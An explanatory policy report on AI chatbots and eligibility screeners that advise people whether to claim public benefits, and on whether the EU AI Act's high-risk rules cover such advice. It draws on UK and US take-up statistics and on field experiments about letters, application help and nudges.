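# AI that advises people on whether to apply for public benefits, and whether AI regulation covers it

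## How people come to claim benefits, and the AI tools that now advise them

Public benefits are payments or services that a state owes to people who meet set conditions, such as having a low income, a disability or a child to support. Most benefits go only to people who apply. Governments, charities and firms now offer AI tools that explain the rules, estimate whether a person qualifies, or fill in the form. These tools never grant or refuse a benefit, but they can change who applies. The EU's AI Act sets duties for AI systems according to how risky their use is, and it is unsettled how far those duties apply to tools that only advise.

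Suppose a 71-year-old woman rents a flat in an English city. She lives on the state pension and the guarantee part of Pension Credit, a top-up for pensioners on low incomes, and she has £18,000 in savings. She asks the chatbot on her council's website whether she can get Housing Benefit, which helps with rent. The reply is that people with more than £16,000 in savings usually cannot get it, so she probably does not qualify, and she never applies. But people who receive the guarantee part of Pension Credit are exempt from that limit, so someone in her position can normally claim.

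This kind of error is called false negative advice, which means telling an entitled person that they do not, or probably do not, qualify. It can be expensive. Pensioner families who were entitled to Housing Benefit and did not claim it missed about £3,700 each on average in the year ending March 2023, according to *Income-related benefits*, a statistical report by Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP). One more question, about Pension Credit, would have reversed the chatbot's reply and brought her money she did not know she was missing.

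### From entitlement to payment

A person is entitled to a benefit when their circumstances meet the conditions in the law. There are usually five steps between becoming entitled and being paid.

1. The person learns that the benefit exists.
2. The person judges their own chances: whether the rules fit them, and whether the sum is worth the trouble.
3. The person applies, which tends to mean a long form and evidence such as bank statements or a tenancy agreement.
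4. Officials, or software that they run, evaluate whether the applicant meets the conditions.
5. The authority decides, notifies the applicant and, if it accepts the claim, pays.

Advisory tools act on the first three steps. DWP's *Background information and methodology 2019 to 2020* lists the reasons why entitled people may not claim, and most of them arise at these steps: people do not know of the benefit, do not know how to apply, do not realise they are entitled, feel a stigma, or think the sum is too small. A tool that explains the rules well could remove several of these obstacles.

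Steps 4 and 5 leave records. A claim creates a file and leads to a decision, which an applicant who loses can usually challenge. Kevin De Liban, a lawyer who founded the group TechTonic Justice, successfully sued the state of Arkansas over an algorithm that set how many hours of home care people received under Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people on low incomes. Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* reports his account that the system cut the hours of thousands of residents and that nobody on the state's staff could explain it for more than a year and a half. Those residents had existing awards, so a lawyer could point to the cuts in court. The woman who gave up at step 2 has no file or letter and does not know that anything went wrong.

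Some benefits need no separate application. Scotland, for example, automatically pays its Child Winter Heating Payment to children who already receive certain disability benefits, as the Scottish Government's *Take-up Rates of Scottish Benefits* (2025) explains. This removes the risk of bad advice about whether to apply for the heating payment, but it makes bad advice about the disability benefits more harmful, because a family that never claims those also misses the heating payment.

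### How much money people leave unclaimed

Take-up is the share of people entitled to a benefit who receive it. Pension Credit, the top-up in the example above, is the best-measured British case. *Call for a National Entitlements Take-Up Strategy* (Safir, 2026), an article for an association of retired civil servants, gives its current take-up as 62%. In 2023/24, up to 910,000 eligible families did not claim it, leaving up to £2.5 billion unclaimed, according to official estimates reported in EconoTimes' *UK Plans to Mail 660,000 Pension Credit Leaflets in Seven Areas*. DWP has since released estimates for the year ending 2025, which are mentioned in a ministerial answer of 30 November (UK Parliament, *Pensioners*, 2026).

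The official series covers only Pension Credit and Housing Benefit for pensioners. DWP says on the series home page, *Income-related benefits*, that it cannot currently estimate take-up of Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age. Researchers at the University of Essex tried to fill this gap in *Unclaimed Support* (2026). They used a computer model of the tax and benefit rules to work out which households in a national survey were entitled to benefits, then compared that with what the households reported receiving. They describe the shortfall between 2008 and 2023 as "substantial and persistent". Policy in Practice, a British firm, estimates a much larger total of £24.1 billion a year, reported in the BBC's *Seven million households missing out on benefits and support*, but this also includes discounted bills for poorer households, so it is not comparable with the DWP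 figures. For the United States, Chen, Esposito and colleagues, in *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, cite more than $228 billion in benefits unclaimed each year.

All of these are estimates of people who are in no authority's records, so they rely on surveys and modelling. They also cannot show why any particular person did not claim. Someone put off by a chatbot is counted the same way as someone who never heard of the benefit, so a country could deploy a bad screener nationwide and its take-up statistics would not show that the screener was stopping people from claiming.

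### Tools already in use

Britain's main example is GOV.UK Chat, a chatbot in the government's mobile app. The Government Digital Service announced its official launch on 14 May 2026 in *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026). Users type questions in ordinary language, and the chatbot writes answers from about 80,000 pages of government guidance, with links to the pages it used. In two earlier public pilots, more than 10,000 people asked 26,000 questions, according to the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). In the weeks after a quiet release in March, people asked most about benefits, tax and driving. The app had 563,000 registered users in May, according to Trendall's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (2026), though each has to opt in to the chatbot.

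The Government Digital Service lists among its safeguards that GOV.UK Chat "does not attempt to provide advice". It also asks users not to share personal information and filters out what they do share. The chatbot therefore differs from a screener, which needs a person's details to work. But the question "can I get Housing Benefit with £18,000 in savings?" contains no name or address, and whoever asks it may well still take the answer as advice. The guidance page, *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025), warns users that AI tools can state false things with confidence and tells them to double-check.

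The United States opened a national portal, America.gov, on 29 September 2026, with Google as technology partner. It draws on more than 29,000 official sources to answer questions about benefits, forms, fees, deadlines and eligibility. Users can speak to it or upload PDF files. For now it only provides information, but support for forms, applications and renewals is due to start in 2027 (Oberoi, 2026, *The US government now has an AI chatbot*). President Trump has said he wants people to eventually get access to health and retirement benefits through the portal, and he signed an order directing all federal agencies to connect their websites to it (New Vision, 2026, *Trump unveils AI chatbot for US government services*).

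Individual US states run most of the benefit programmes that people there ask about, and their tools vary widely. Axios reports that some states are introducing chatbots to answer Medicaid recipients' questions about eligibility, and that New Hampshire officials are working with Google's Gemini model to simplify how people submit information when they start an unemployment claim. Florida's legislators put money in the state's 2027 budget for an AI system to check a user's eligibility for SNAP, the federal food benefit. It is unclear whether people would run this check before they apply, which would make it an advisory tool, or the state would run it on claims already filed, which would make it part of the official evaluation at step 4.

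Medicaid and SNAP will bring in stricter work requirements and more frequent eligibility checks in 2027, so more people will have reason to ask whether they still qualify, and states will have fewer staff hours to answer them. Amanda Renteria, who heads the non-profit Code for America, told Axios that states should watch for sharp drops in eligibility as a sign that an AI system needs correcting. That is sensible for systems that assess claims, but it would miss a faulty tool at step 2, because the people it turned away would never enter the eligibility figures.

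Eligibility screeners inside official chatbots were still rare in 2025. Salas, Rivera and Singh, whose study Rutgers University summarised, examined the SNAP websites of all 50 states and six territories. They found chatbots on 11 of the 56 sites. Only four of those chatbots offered Spanish, and only Montana's included an eligibility screener. The researchers think a screener could greatly improve the service, and argue that a chatbot that misreads questions or works badly in Spanish becomes a gatekeeper. Both points seem right, because people who speak little English have the most to gain from a good tool and the fewest ways to notice a bad one.

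Code for America's *Designing Chatbots That Improve the Experience of Accessing Benefits* describes two chatbots that people use closer to the point of applying. Maryland's chatbot for Summer EBT, a grocery benefit for school-age children, helped families find out whether they needed to apply, since the state enrols some children from records it already holds. A family wrongly told that it didn't need to apply would wait for money that nobody is processing. In New York, nearly half of the people who used Wanda, the virtual assistant for WIC, a food programme for mothers and young children, believed they were starting their application, but Wanda only gave information. A person can therefore drop out at step 3 without receiving any false advice, because they think they have already applied.

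Other AI tools are built for caseworkers, the staff who help people through the benefits system, rather than for applicants. Nava Labs, a philanthropically funded division of the US company Nava Public Benefit Corporation, has built prototypes of five such tools. By December 2025 it had finished piloting a chatbot that explains programme rules. It had also begun piloting a form-filling assistant, which gathers data from various sources to complete benefit applications, and a tool that suggests programmes a client might use. A caseworker who knows the rules can catch an error before it reaches the client. Applicants who use this kind of software directly, as the plans for America.gov envisage, would not have that safeguard.

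### How the AI Act sorts systems

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, is the leading example of risk-tier regulation. The European Parliament's research note *AI Act* (2025) explains that the Act's duties depend on the risk category into which a system's use falls. The Act bans a short list of practices outright. Providers of high-risk systems (those who develop a system and put it on the market or into service) must manage risks, control data quality and document how the system works, while deployers (those who use it under their own authority) must, among other things, ensure human oversight. Annex III lists the main high-risk uses, which include certain uses in public benefits, credit and recruitment. A lower tier carries transparency duties, chiefly that people must know when they are talking to a machine. Most other AI systems face few duties or none. The tier can therefore decide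 whether a benefits chatbot's provider needs a full risk-management system or little more than an on-screen notice. The high-risk duties have not yet taken effect. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* describes the amending regulation of July 2026 that postponed them, and *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for Annex III.

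### Six test tools

The British and American systems above fall under the AI Act only if someone offers or uses them in the EU, but tools with the same designs could appear anywhere. This report therefore applies each law in turn to the same six simplified tools, labelled A to F.

| Tool | Who runs it | What it does | Steps it touches |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A public authority | A chatbot that gives general information about benefits | 1 and 2 |
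| B | A public authority | A screener that takes a person's facts and outputs whether they probably qualify | 2 |
| C | A public authority | A tool that matches a person to benefits and pre-fills the forms | 1 to 3 |
| D | A public authority | A model that selects whom to invite to apply | 1 |
| E | A charity or firm with no public mandate | The same as B | 2 |
| F | An AI company | A general-purpose assistant, asked the same question | 1 and 2, sometimes 3 |

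The woman with £18,000 in savings could lose out through any of the four tools. Tool A gives her the general savings limit accurately, and she draws the wrong conclusion from it herself. Tool B uses her age, rent and savings to produce the wrong conclusion for her. Tool C leaves Housing Benefit off her list of matches and doesn't show her a form for it. Tool D never selects her to receive a letter, so she could miss out without being told anything untrue.

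Each tool could also be the reason she gets paid. Tool C may help most if someone finds forms exhausting. Tool D is the only one that reaches people who would never think to ask. Britain already does simpler outreach. DWP announced in October 2026 that it would send 660,000 Pension Credit leaflets to seven areas. A model could target individual households instead, and the charities Independent Age and Age UK are calling for a take-up strategy that is, among other things, "data-powered". More precise targeting would waste fewer letters, but a household that the model wrongly scored as unlikely to qualify would not get one.

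Tools B and E differ only in their owner. An online benefits calculator on a charity's website can ask the same questions as a council's screener and give the same answer, so any difference in how the law treats them has to depend on ownership. Tool F raises the question of purpose, because its maker offers it for almost everything, not just benefits. It may already be the most used of the six. The Government Digital Service quotes figures from Ofcom, the British communications regulator, showing that 54% of adults say they use AI tools, up from 31% a year earlier, and that three-quarters of online adults at least sometimes read AI-written search summaries.

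The six kinds of tool are less distinct than they appear in the table. GOV.UK Chat runs on the same large language model as Claude, the general-purpose assistant made by the company Anthropic, so one model can serve as tool A in a government app and as tool F on the company's own site. America.gov began as a tool A and, if its builders keep to their timetable, will take on much of tool C's work in 2027 under the same name and web address.

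## The difference between advising and deciding

The chatbot told the 71-year-old woman that she probably did not qualify for Housing Benefit, but only her council could refuse a claim. She never made one, so she received no Housing Benefit, just like someone whose claim the council had refused. Whether the law should treat the two cases alike depends partly on what kind of output the chatbot gave her.

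### Five kinds of output

- Information is a statement about the rules that would be the same for everyone who asked. "People with more than £16,000 in savings usually cannot get Housing Benefit" is information.
- Personalised advice applies the rules to one person's facts and gives that person a conclusion, such as "you probably do not qualify".
- A recommendation suggests an action or outcome to somebody who can reject it. It may go to the applicant ("claim Pension Credit first") or to an official ("refuse this claim").
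- A preparatory step gets material ready for a later assessment without assessing anything, as when software translates a claim form.
- A decision settles whether the authority will pay, how much, or for how long.

A recommendation can become a decision, depending on how people use it. The European Commission's *Commission guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) treat a recommendation as a decision once a system applies it automatically. If software marks a claim "refuse", the mark is a recommendation when an official studies the file before acting, but a decision when the software sends the refusal letter itself. The woman also applied the chatbot's conclusion without checking it, but she was deciding whether to ask for the money, not whether the council would pay it.

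Some US federal agencies have built tools that give general information, and others have built tools that give personalised advice. Blank and Osofsky (2023), in *Automated Agencies*, studied these tools for a federal advisory body and interviewed officials responsible for them. Emma, the immigration service's chatbot, identifies the topic of a question and returns a standard text on it. The tax authority's Interactive Tax Assistant asks set questions and then gives an answer. Officials responsible for tools like Emma stressed that the tools offered only information, and one said the tool would never tell users that they are eligible. As with GOV.UK Chat, users may well take the information as advice.

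### Three tests that can disagree

Three criteria can separate advice from decisions. The first is legal effect, or whether the output by itself changes anyone's rights or duties. The second is influence, or how much the output changes what happens. The third is the recipient, who may be an official who handles claims or a person who might make one. The table applies these criteria to the six test tools and, for comparison, to a chatbot that answers an official's legal questions about one applicant's claim.

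| Tool | Legal effect | Possible influence on who gets paid | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: general chatbot | None | Low if the person reads further, high if she stops there | Possible applicant |
| B: official screener | None | High if the person believes it | Possible applicant |
| C: matching and pre-filling | None until the person submits a form | High, because it sets which benefits she sees | Possible applicant |
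| D: model that selects whom to invite | None | High for people who would not otherwise hear of the benefit | The authority |
| E: private screener | None | Same as B | Possible applicant |
| F: general-purpose assistant | None | Same as A or B, depending on the question | Possible applicant |
| Official's legal chatbot | None | High if the official relies on it | Official |

None of these tools grants or refuses anything, so legal effect doesn't distinguish them. Yet the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give the official's legal chatbot as an example of a high-risk system, because its answers materially influence the official's decision. The Commission puts a system much like tool C, which matches people with public support services and pre-fills their applications, outside the high-risk benefits category. Besides having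 different recipients from the chatbot, the matching system uses anonymised data, and the Commission describes its purpose as supporting the delivery of services, not evaluating eligibility.

Ranking the tools by influence would not obviously give the same order. An official whose chatbot gives a wrong legal answer has some chance of noticing, because knowing the rules is part of the job, but a person whose list of matches leaves out Housing Benefit has no reason to look for it. Tool D is odder still, because its output goes to the authority, as the output of the official's chatbot does, but there is no claim to handle.

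Data protection lawyers have a similar problem with procedures inside a single organisation. In *Is That Your Final Decision?*, Binns and Veale (2021) consider procedures that combine automated and human stages, and find it ambiguous where the decision is made. An early automated step can rule out an outcome even though a human acts later, so focusing on the last step can miss the one that mattered. Advice before a claim is an extreme case, because someone advised not to apply may never reach the later steps.

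### The argument for a regulatory gap

Those who think AI regulation misses something important here can put their case in five steps:

1. A person who does not apply for a benefit gets nothing, just as a person does after a refusal.
2. AI advice changes who applies.
3. In public benefits, the strictest duties in AI law attach only to systems that evaluate eligibility, or that grant or refuse benefits.
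4. Advice to a possible applicant does neither.
5. So an AI tool can change who gets benefits without falling under those duties.

Premise 2 is a claim about behaviour that only evidence can settle. Premise 3 is a fair description of the AI Act. The European Commission reads Annex III as an exhaustive list, and the benefits entry covers systems that public authorities, or others acting for them, use to evaluate eligibility or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim benefits. One of the Commission's reasons for the entry is that a faulty system might wrongly find someone ineligible. Advice that wrongly tells people they are ineligible does the same to those who have not yet claimed.

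Premise 4 is the easiest to dispute. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, a system that only evaluates eligibility is high-risk even if nobody later uses it to grant or refuse a benefit. Tool B tells people whether they probably qualify, which sounds a lot like evaluating eligibility. The premise is easier to defend for tools E and F, which no public authority runs. The draft is not binding, and the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reported that the Commission planned to adopt final guidelines by the end of 2026.

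### Is not applying the same as a refusal?

In money terms, premise 1 is close to exact, leaving aside the few benefits that authorities pay automatically. British statute goes further and makes claiming part of entitlement. With some exceptions, "no person shall be entitled to any benefit unless" they claim it in the prescribed manner and time. The same rule appears in the Upper Tribunal's *SSWP v Buckley (BB)* (2026). An earlier Upper Tribunal case (2023) concerned migrants who met the conditions for Universal Credit but had no National Insurance numbers. They were not entitled to the money because they still had to make a valid claim. Take-up statistics use "entitled" more loosely, for anyone who meets the conditions. In Ireland, where the AI Act applies, the 1993 text in the Irish Statute Book also makes claiming a condition of the right to any benefit, and it allows regulations to disqualify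 people who claim too late.

The woman who did not apply can still claim, with no refusal on her file. But she receives nothing like a refusal letter, which prompts people to appeal or claim again. If a deadline passes before she claims, she may never recover the earlier payments.

She also has no statement of reasons and nothing to appeal against. David Super described this problem long before chatbots, in *Offering an Invisible Hand* (2004). He argued that after the 1996 welfare reforms, American states increasingly arranged their programmes so that a family's failure to receive money looked like the family's own choice. They could do this with extra appointments and paperwork, or through junior staff who decided what information to give out. Super called this informal rationing. An agency can be sure that a hurdle will put off some eligible people without knowing which ones, so critics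 struggle to identify anyone who has been harmed. An advocate who does find a deterred family should help it apply, but the critics can then no longer use that family as an example.

Going to court is no easier because, as Super points out, American judges usually want a claimant with a definite injury and are skeptical of complaints that a policy merely made harm more likely. Administrative hearings, where claimants contest an agency's decisions, do little for people who do not know that the benefit exists, because they will not know about the hearings either.

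Refusals also leave files that auditors can check. In the US food stamp programme, state reviewers examined samples of denials and terminations and found 3.57% of them wrong in the 2000 financial year. No reviewer can draw a sample of people who read an answer on a screen and gave up, and statistics provide at most a hint of such cases. Super noticed that the number of families on cash assistance fell by about 2% in each of the two years after the recession of March 2001, whereas it had risen by 11% and then 7% after the recession of 1990. He suspected that a hidden process was turning families away, but he accepted that they might have been choosing freely not to claim, and he could not tell which from the figures.

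A refused person's right to appeal is worth less in practice than on paper. Food stamp hearings in a year came to only 0.5% of the average monthly number of families on the programme, and in most states the great majority of people who went through with a hearing got nothing. The files matter more, because an auditor or a lawyer can use them on behalf of people who never complained.

Premise 1 therefore holds for money, which is enough for the five-step argument. The two situations differ in the remedies available, and the person who never applied is mostly worse off.

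### The case for treating advice lightly

There are good reasons not to regulate advice as if it were a decision, and the oldest is about autonomy. Thomas Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), distinguished command from counsel. People can have a duty to obey a command but not to follow counsel, because the harm of ignoring counsel is their own. He concluded that someone who asks for counsel cannot fairly punish the person who gives it. The economist Richard Thaler and the lawyer Cass Sunstein made a related argument in *Nudge* (2008), that governments may shape choice architecture, meaning the way options reach people, such as their order, wording and defaults, so long as they leave every option open. Advice about benefits meets that condition. Super himself grants that more reliance on claimants' genuine choices can give them more autonomy and improve who gets the money.

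The problem with this argument is the word "genuine". A pre-filled form or a clearer letter makes one option easier and leaves the person correctly informed about the options. False negative advice leaves every option open but misinforms the person about them. In United States criminal law, a defendant who gives up an important right must do so knowingly and voluntarily. Super contrasts that standard with benefits law, under which a person who did not apply loses the benefit whatever the reason. It is hard to hold the woman responsible for a choice she based on the council's own mistaken advice, especially as most people have nobody to check it with. Blank and Osofsky argue that government explanations of the law are in practice binding because many, if not most, people cannot get a lawyer to read the law for them.

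Another reason to treat advice differently from decisions is that people should be free to share information. They discuss benefit rules in newspapers, in advice centres and at home, and nobody wants them to file risk assessments first. Governments have a particular reason to share information, because many agencies have a duty to explain the law as well as enforce it. *Automated Legal Guidance* (Blank and Osofsky, 2025) starts from this duty. The argument is strong for tool A, which does much the same job as a leaflet, but weaker for tool B, which collects a person's details to reach a conclusion about them.

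Some lawmakers would regulate advice far more heavily than the AI Act does. A New York Senate bill would ban AI chatbots from giving legal advice and let users sue the owners for damages, even if the chatbot disclosed that it was an AI, according to *New York moves to ban chatbots from giving legal advice*. The bill had passed one committee 6–0 when that report appeared. Such a ban would probably remove good benefits advice along with the bad.

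The strongest reason to regulate advice lightly, I think most people who run these services would agree, is that the help is cheap and the alternative is often no help. In 2021, America's tax authority answered 11% of the calls to its customer service staff, after an average wait of 20 minutes. Emma, the US immigration service's chatbot, has answered more than 35 million questions. Suppose that 1,000 entitled pensioners use a council's screener, and that 600 of them would have claimed without it. The screener wrongly puts off 20 of the 600 but prompts 100 of the other 400 to claim, so claims rise from 600 to 680. If heavy rules led the council to withdraw the screener, the group would be worse off. But the 20 still miss out on benefits they are entitled to, and the overall rise in claims hides their loss.

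A mistake by an automated tool can also mislead more people than a mistake by one member of staff. If a tired staff member forgets an exception, the next caller may get someone better. An automated tool gives everyone the same answer. Blank and Osofsky count this consistency as a benefit, but it means a missing exception misleads everyone it applies to. Officials told them that "people don't read and they don't want a lot of content", which puts pressure on agencies to leave exceptions out.

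Blank and Osofsky tested the tax authority's assistant with the case of a student on a swimming scholarship. It asked whether she had received the money in return for services. Her parents would probably say yes, because she had to attend swim meets and fundraising events. The assistant then told them that the scholarship was taxable. Under the authority's own published ruling, an athletic scholarship is tax-free if the student would keep it even when unable to compete, for example because of injury. The assistant never asked about that, much as the council's chatbot never asked about Pension Credit.

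## What the evidence shows about who applies and why

The case for a regulatory gap rests partly on the claim that AI advice changes who applies. Long before chatbots, economists tested the broader claim that information and help change who applies. They varied the letters, forms or help that potential applicants received, then counted how many claimed benefits. These experiments did not use AI, but they measured how people respond to information and help at the steps where advisory tools now work. Some also recorded which people responded, which matters as much as how many did.

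### How a possible applicant weighs a claim

Finkelstein and Notowidigdo (2019), in *Take-up and Targeting*, start from a simple model of how people decide whether to apply for a benefit. A person who misjudges a benefit worth B acts as though it were worth (1 + ε)B, where ε measures the error. At ε = 0 the person is right, and at ε = −0.5 they expect half of what they would get. They apply if the expected gain outweighs the time, paperwork and stigma of applying.

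Doubt about qualifying can enter the model in the same way. A pensioner who would get £3,700 a year in Housing Benefit, but thinks she has a one in ten chance of qualifying, has an ε of −0.9, so she compares the effort of applying with £370. Better information moves ε towards zero, and practical help reduces the effort of applying. False negative advice moves ε towards −1. If she believes it completely, she expects to get nothing, so even a one-minute form won't seem worth filling in.

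### What a letter can do

The earned income tax credit is a cash payment from the US tax authority to low-paid workers. About a quarter of those entitled do not claim it. Bhargava and Manoli worked with the tax authority to find out why (*Psychological Frictions and the Incomplete Take-Up of Social Benefits*, 2015). In November 2010 the authority wrote to 35,050 Californians who had filed a tax return, appeared to qualify, and had already ignored one reminder. To claim, they only had to sign a short worksheet and post it back in a stamped envelope.

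The researchers randomly varied the mailing. Of the people sent a plain notice and a short worksheet, 23% claimed. The table gives the effect of each change to that version.

| Change to the plain mailing | Change in the share who claimed |
|---|---|
| Headline stating the maximum credit | +8 points |
| Denser, two-page notice | −6 points |
| Longer worksheet with more eligibility questions | −4 points |
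| Extra flyer explaining the programme | −4 points |
| Headline saying that four in five people claim | −4 points |
| Estimate of how long the worksheet takes | −1 point |
| Promise of no penalty for honest mistakes | No clear effect |

With both the dense notice and the long worksheet, only 14% claimed. Everyone in the experiment already met the conditions covered by the long worksheet's extra questions, so those questions excluded nobody. In a separate online survey of 2,800 people, those who saw the long worksheet did not find it more complicated, but they rated their chance of being eligible about 7 points lower on a scale of 0 to 100. The extra questions seem to have made people doubt that they qualified.

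That is a warning for tool B, the official screener, which is mostly eligibility questions. But a screener, unlike the worksheet, ends with a conclusion, and a clear "you probably qualify" might more than undo the doubt. In the survey, the headline offering up to $457 had that kind of effect, raising people's estimate of their own eligibility by 24 points. Among people with children, though, headlines above $5,000 raised claims by only 4 to 6 points, compared with 13 points for a headline of $3,043.

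Everyone in this experiment received a letter, so it can't show how many would have claimed without one. Bhargava and Manoli infer that the mailing caused the claims because claims jumped soon after it went out. The comparisons between versions of the letter are firmer because recipients were randomly assigned to them. The recipients were also unusual. Their average unclaimed credit was $511, against $2,185 for people who claim in the normal way, and they had already passed up two chances to claim. The authority refused only about 1% of the resulting claims, but it had checked its records for signs of eligibility before writing to anyone, whereas a public chatbot answers anyone who uses it.

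### Help with the application

Finkelstein and Notowidigdo compared giving people information with giving them help with applying. They identified about 30,000 people in Pennsylvania aged 60 or over who were on Medicaid but not SNAP, the federal food benefit, and so probably qualified for it. One group heard nothing. A second got a letter and a reminder postcard saying that they probably qualified, with the state's phone number. A third got almost the same letter, with the number of a charity, Benefits Data Trust, instead. Its staff told callers whether they were likely to qualify and for how much, filled in the application, helped gather documents, submitted the form and dealt with follow-up questions.

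Nine months later, 6% of the first group had enrolled, 11% of the second and 18% of the third. About 90% of the effect remained after 23 months. Leaving out the reminder postcard cut the effect of the letter by about a fifth, which suggests that some people had forgotten or not paid attention.

About 30% of people phoned in each of the two groups that got letters, so the extra enrolment in the group offered help came from what happened after they called. The state approved about three-quarters of applications in every group, so the help worked mainly by getting more people to apply. It took an average of 47 minutes on the phone for each caller who ended up applying. By the researchers' rough estimate, the letter alone cost about $20 for each extra person enrolled, and the letter with help about $60.

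An earlier trial by the economist Eric Bettinger and colleagues found a larger difference. The tax preparation company H&R Block gave some families information about student aid and offered others help with the application form as well, using details from their tax returns. Finkelstein and Notowidigdo report that information alone had no detectable effect on college enrolment among low-income high school seniors, while information plus help raised it by 8 percentage points. In its summary *The Role of Application Assistance and Information in College Decisions*, J-PAL, a research network that runs such trials, puts the cost at about $88 per participant, or $1,100 for each additional enrolment among students who depended on their parents. The figure for other students was $5,833, which implies that the same help led only about 1.5 in every 100 of them to enrol.

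The researchers thought a more automated version would cost less. Tool C, which matches people to benefits and pre-fills forms, is roughly that version. If it did even half as well as the charity's staff, at a few cents a conversation, it would be among the cheapest known ways to raise take-up. But the staff also tracked down documents and answered the state's questions, so people using a tool that stops at a pre-filled form might drop out at those later stages.

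### Messages that changed nothing

Letters and texts can also fail completely, even when researchers design them carefully. *Can Nudges Increase Take-Up of the EITC?* (Linos, Prohofsky and colleagues, 2022) reports six trials in California in 2018 and 2019, with about a million observations. The trials tested messages encouraging poor households to claim the federal tax credit and a similar state one, together worth as much as $5,500 to a single parent earning around $7,000 with two children. The state tax agency, a charity and county welfare offices sent the messages. Different versions stated the average credit, gave a personal estimate, used a formal or informal layout, or pointed to a free tax clinic, a website or a phone line.

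None of the messages had a meaningful effect on tax filing or claims. One trial covered about 200,000 households that had no tax return on record for the previous three years. The tax agency sent letters to some of them and nothing to the rest. About 9% went on to file a return and 2.4% claimed the credit, and no feature of the letters shifted either figure by more than about 0.2 percentage points. People did notice the messages. About 10% of those who got a text clicked the link, a high rate for unsolicited messages.

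Linos and colleagues think the main reason is the difficulty of the task. The Californians who received letters in 2010 had already filed a tax return and only had to sign a worksheet, while the households in the later trials had to file a return, in many cases for the first time in years. The researchers also note that successful experiments often involved people already in touch with the government, such as the pensioners on Medicaid. This second explanation cannot fully account for the difference, because two of the six trials texted people who were already receiving food benefits, most of whom had filed a return the year before, and those texts had no effect either.

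Referring people to help is also a weaker intervention than helping them directly. The charity in Pennsylvania completed the application with the caller during the call. The Californian messages referred people to other services, including volunteer tax clinics, which some claimants in earlier research had described as slow and even rude. A chatbot that ends its reply with a link to the claim form is more like the Californian messages.

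### How large are the effects on average?

Researchers call a small change of this kind a nudge, meaning that it alters how a choice is presented but not the options or the money at stake. Their estimates of a nudge's usual effect vary widely.

In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) collected 126 trials with 23 million participants, including every trial run by two of the largest American "nudge units", which are teams that test such changes for governments. They compared the results with those of trials published in academic journals. The average nudge raised take-up of whatever it promoted by 8.7 percentage points in the journal trials, but by only 1.4 points in the nudge units' trials.

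In DellaVigna and Linos's analysis, selective publication explains about 70% of the gap. Small trials produce noisy estimates, and only the large estimates look worth publishing, so the published average is too high. Most of the remaining gap comes from differences between the nudges. Governments mostly send letters, postcards and emails, and fewer than 1% of their nudges involve in-person conversation. Before publishing, DellaVigna and Linos also asked people to predict the nudge units' results. Most guessed too high, but people who ran nudges professionally were almost exactly right.

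The same dispute arose in 2022 over a wider set of studies. In *The Effectiveness of Nudging*, Mertens, Herberz and colleagues combined more than 200 studies from fields such as food, health and finance. They found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations, usually described as small to medium, and signs of moderate publication bias. In *No Evidence for Nudging After Adjusting for Publication Bias*, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues reanalysed the same data with a method that estimates how many unimpressive results went unpublished, and the average fell to 0.04, close to zero. They added that the effects varied so much that some nudges may well work. *Scaling Nudges* (2025) again describes inconsistent findings across trials and smaller effects than expected at scale.

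The critics are probably right about the average effect of nudges, but this matters less for benefits advice than it may seem. The tax credit and food benefit experiments were large, and the nudge units' average of 1.4 percentage points comes from complete sets of trials, so publication bias cannot explain those effects. Small effects can also change the outcome for many people. If a national chatbot shifted claims by 1.4 percentage points among a million people entitled to a benefit, 14,000 of them would gain or lose it. Many nudges in the disputed studies only rearranged options, such as by moving fruit to the front of a canteen, whereas advice about eligibility changes what people believe about the money they could get. Bhargava and Manoli found that this was one of the things that drove claims.

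### Which people apply

Two tools could produce the same number of claims but from different people. Economists have long disagreed about which people a difficult application process puts off. In 1982, Albert Nichols and Richard Zeckhauser theorised that hassle can be useful because people who could earn good money with their time will not spend it queuing, so those who apply are the ones who need the benefit most. The opposing view, from behavioural economics, is that poverty uses up attention and energy, so hassle puts off the people the benefit is for.

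*Who Is Screened Out?* (Deshpande and Li, 2019) studied 118 closures of Social Security field offices in the United States from 2000 onwards. Staff in these offices help people claim disability benefits but, like an advisory tool, do not judge whether anyone is disabled. The study compared areas that lost their nearest office with areas that would lose theirs more than two years later.

After a closure, applications fell by 10% and the number of people awarded benefits fell by 16%. The chance that an application succeeded therefore fell to about 93% of its previous level (0.84 ÷ 0.90), which means the people who gave up would have been more likely to succeed than those who still applied. The effect lasted for at least two years, and a smaller one appeared around neighbouring offices, which had become busier.

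| Applicants, grouped by how their claims normally end | Change in applications after a closure |
|---|---|
| Never awarded benefits | −5% |
| Refused at first, awarded on appeal | −34% |
| Awarded at first, condition might improve | −17% |
| Awarded at first, condition not expected to improve | −3% |

The largest loss was among people with genuine but less obvious cases, who win only after an appeal. Applications also fell by 14% among people who had not finished high school, against 5% among college graduates, and by 11% among the lowest earners, against 4% among the highest. A screener could easily repeat this pattern. If its developers trained it to predict the first official decision, it would correctly predict that many people in the table's second row would be denied at first, and would tell them that they probably do not qualify.

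The average wait at the remaining offices rose by only about five minutes, and the time to process an application by only about three days. Deshpande and Li attribute 54% of the fall in applications to this congestion, only 4% to longer journeys, and the rest to other difficulties of switching to a new office. Online filing rose by 14%, mostly among high school graduates, but this was far too little to make up for the lost applications.

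They estimate that the closures cost society 5.4 times as much as they saved, if the government's standard of disability is the right one. Under a much stricter standard, which counts only the most severely disabled as deserving, they estimate that the closures were a net gain. Judging the closures therefore requires deciding who should receive benefits, which the evidence on who stops applying does not settle.

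The Pennsylvania trial seems at first to support the opposite theory. The extra people who enrolled after a letter, with or without help, were on average less needy than those who enrolled without any prompting. They qualified for smaller benefits, had been in better health, and were more likely to be white and to speak English as their first language. Finkelstein and Notowidigdo calculate that the outreach would have done substantially more good if it had reached needier people, who seemed to underestimate the benefit most.

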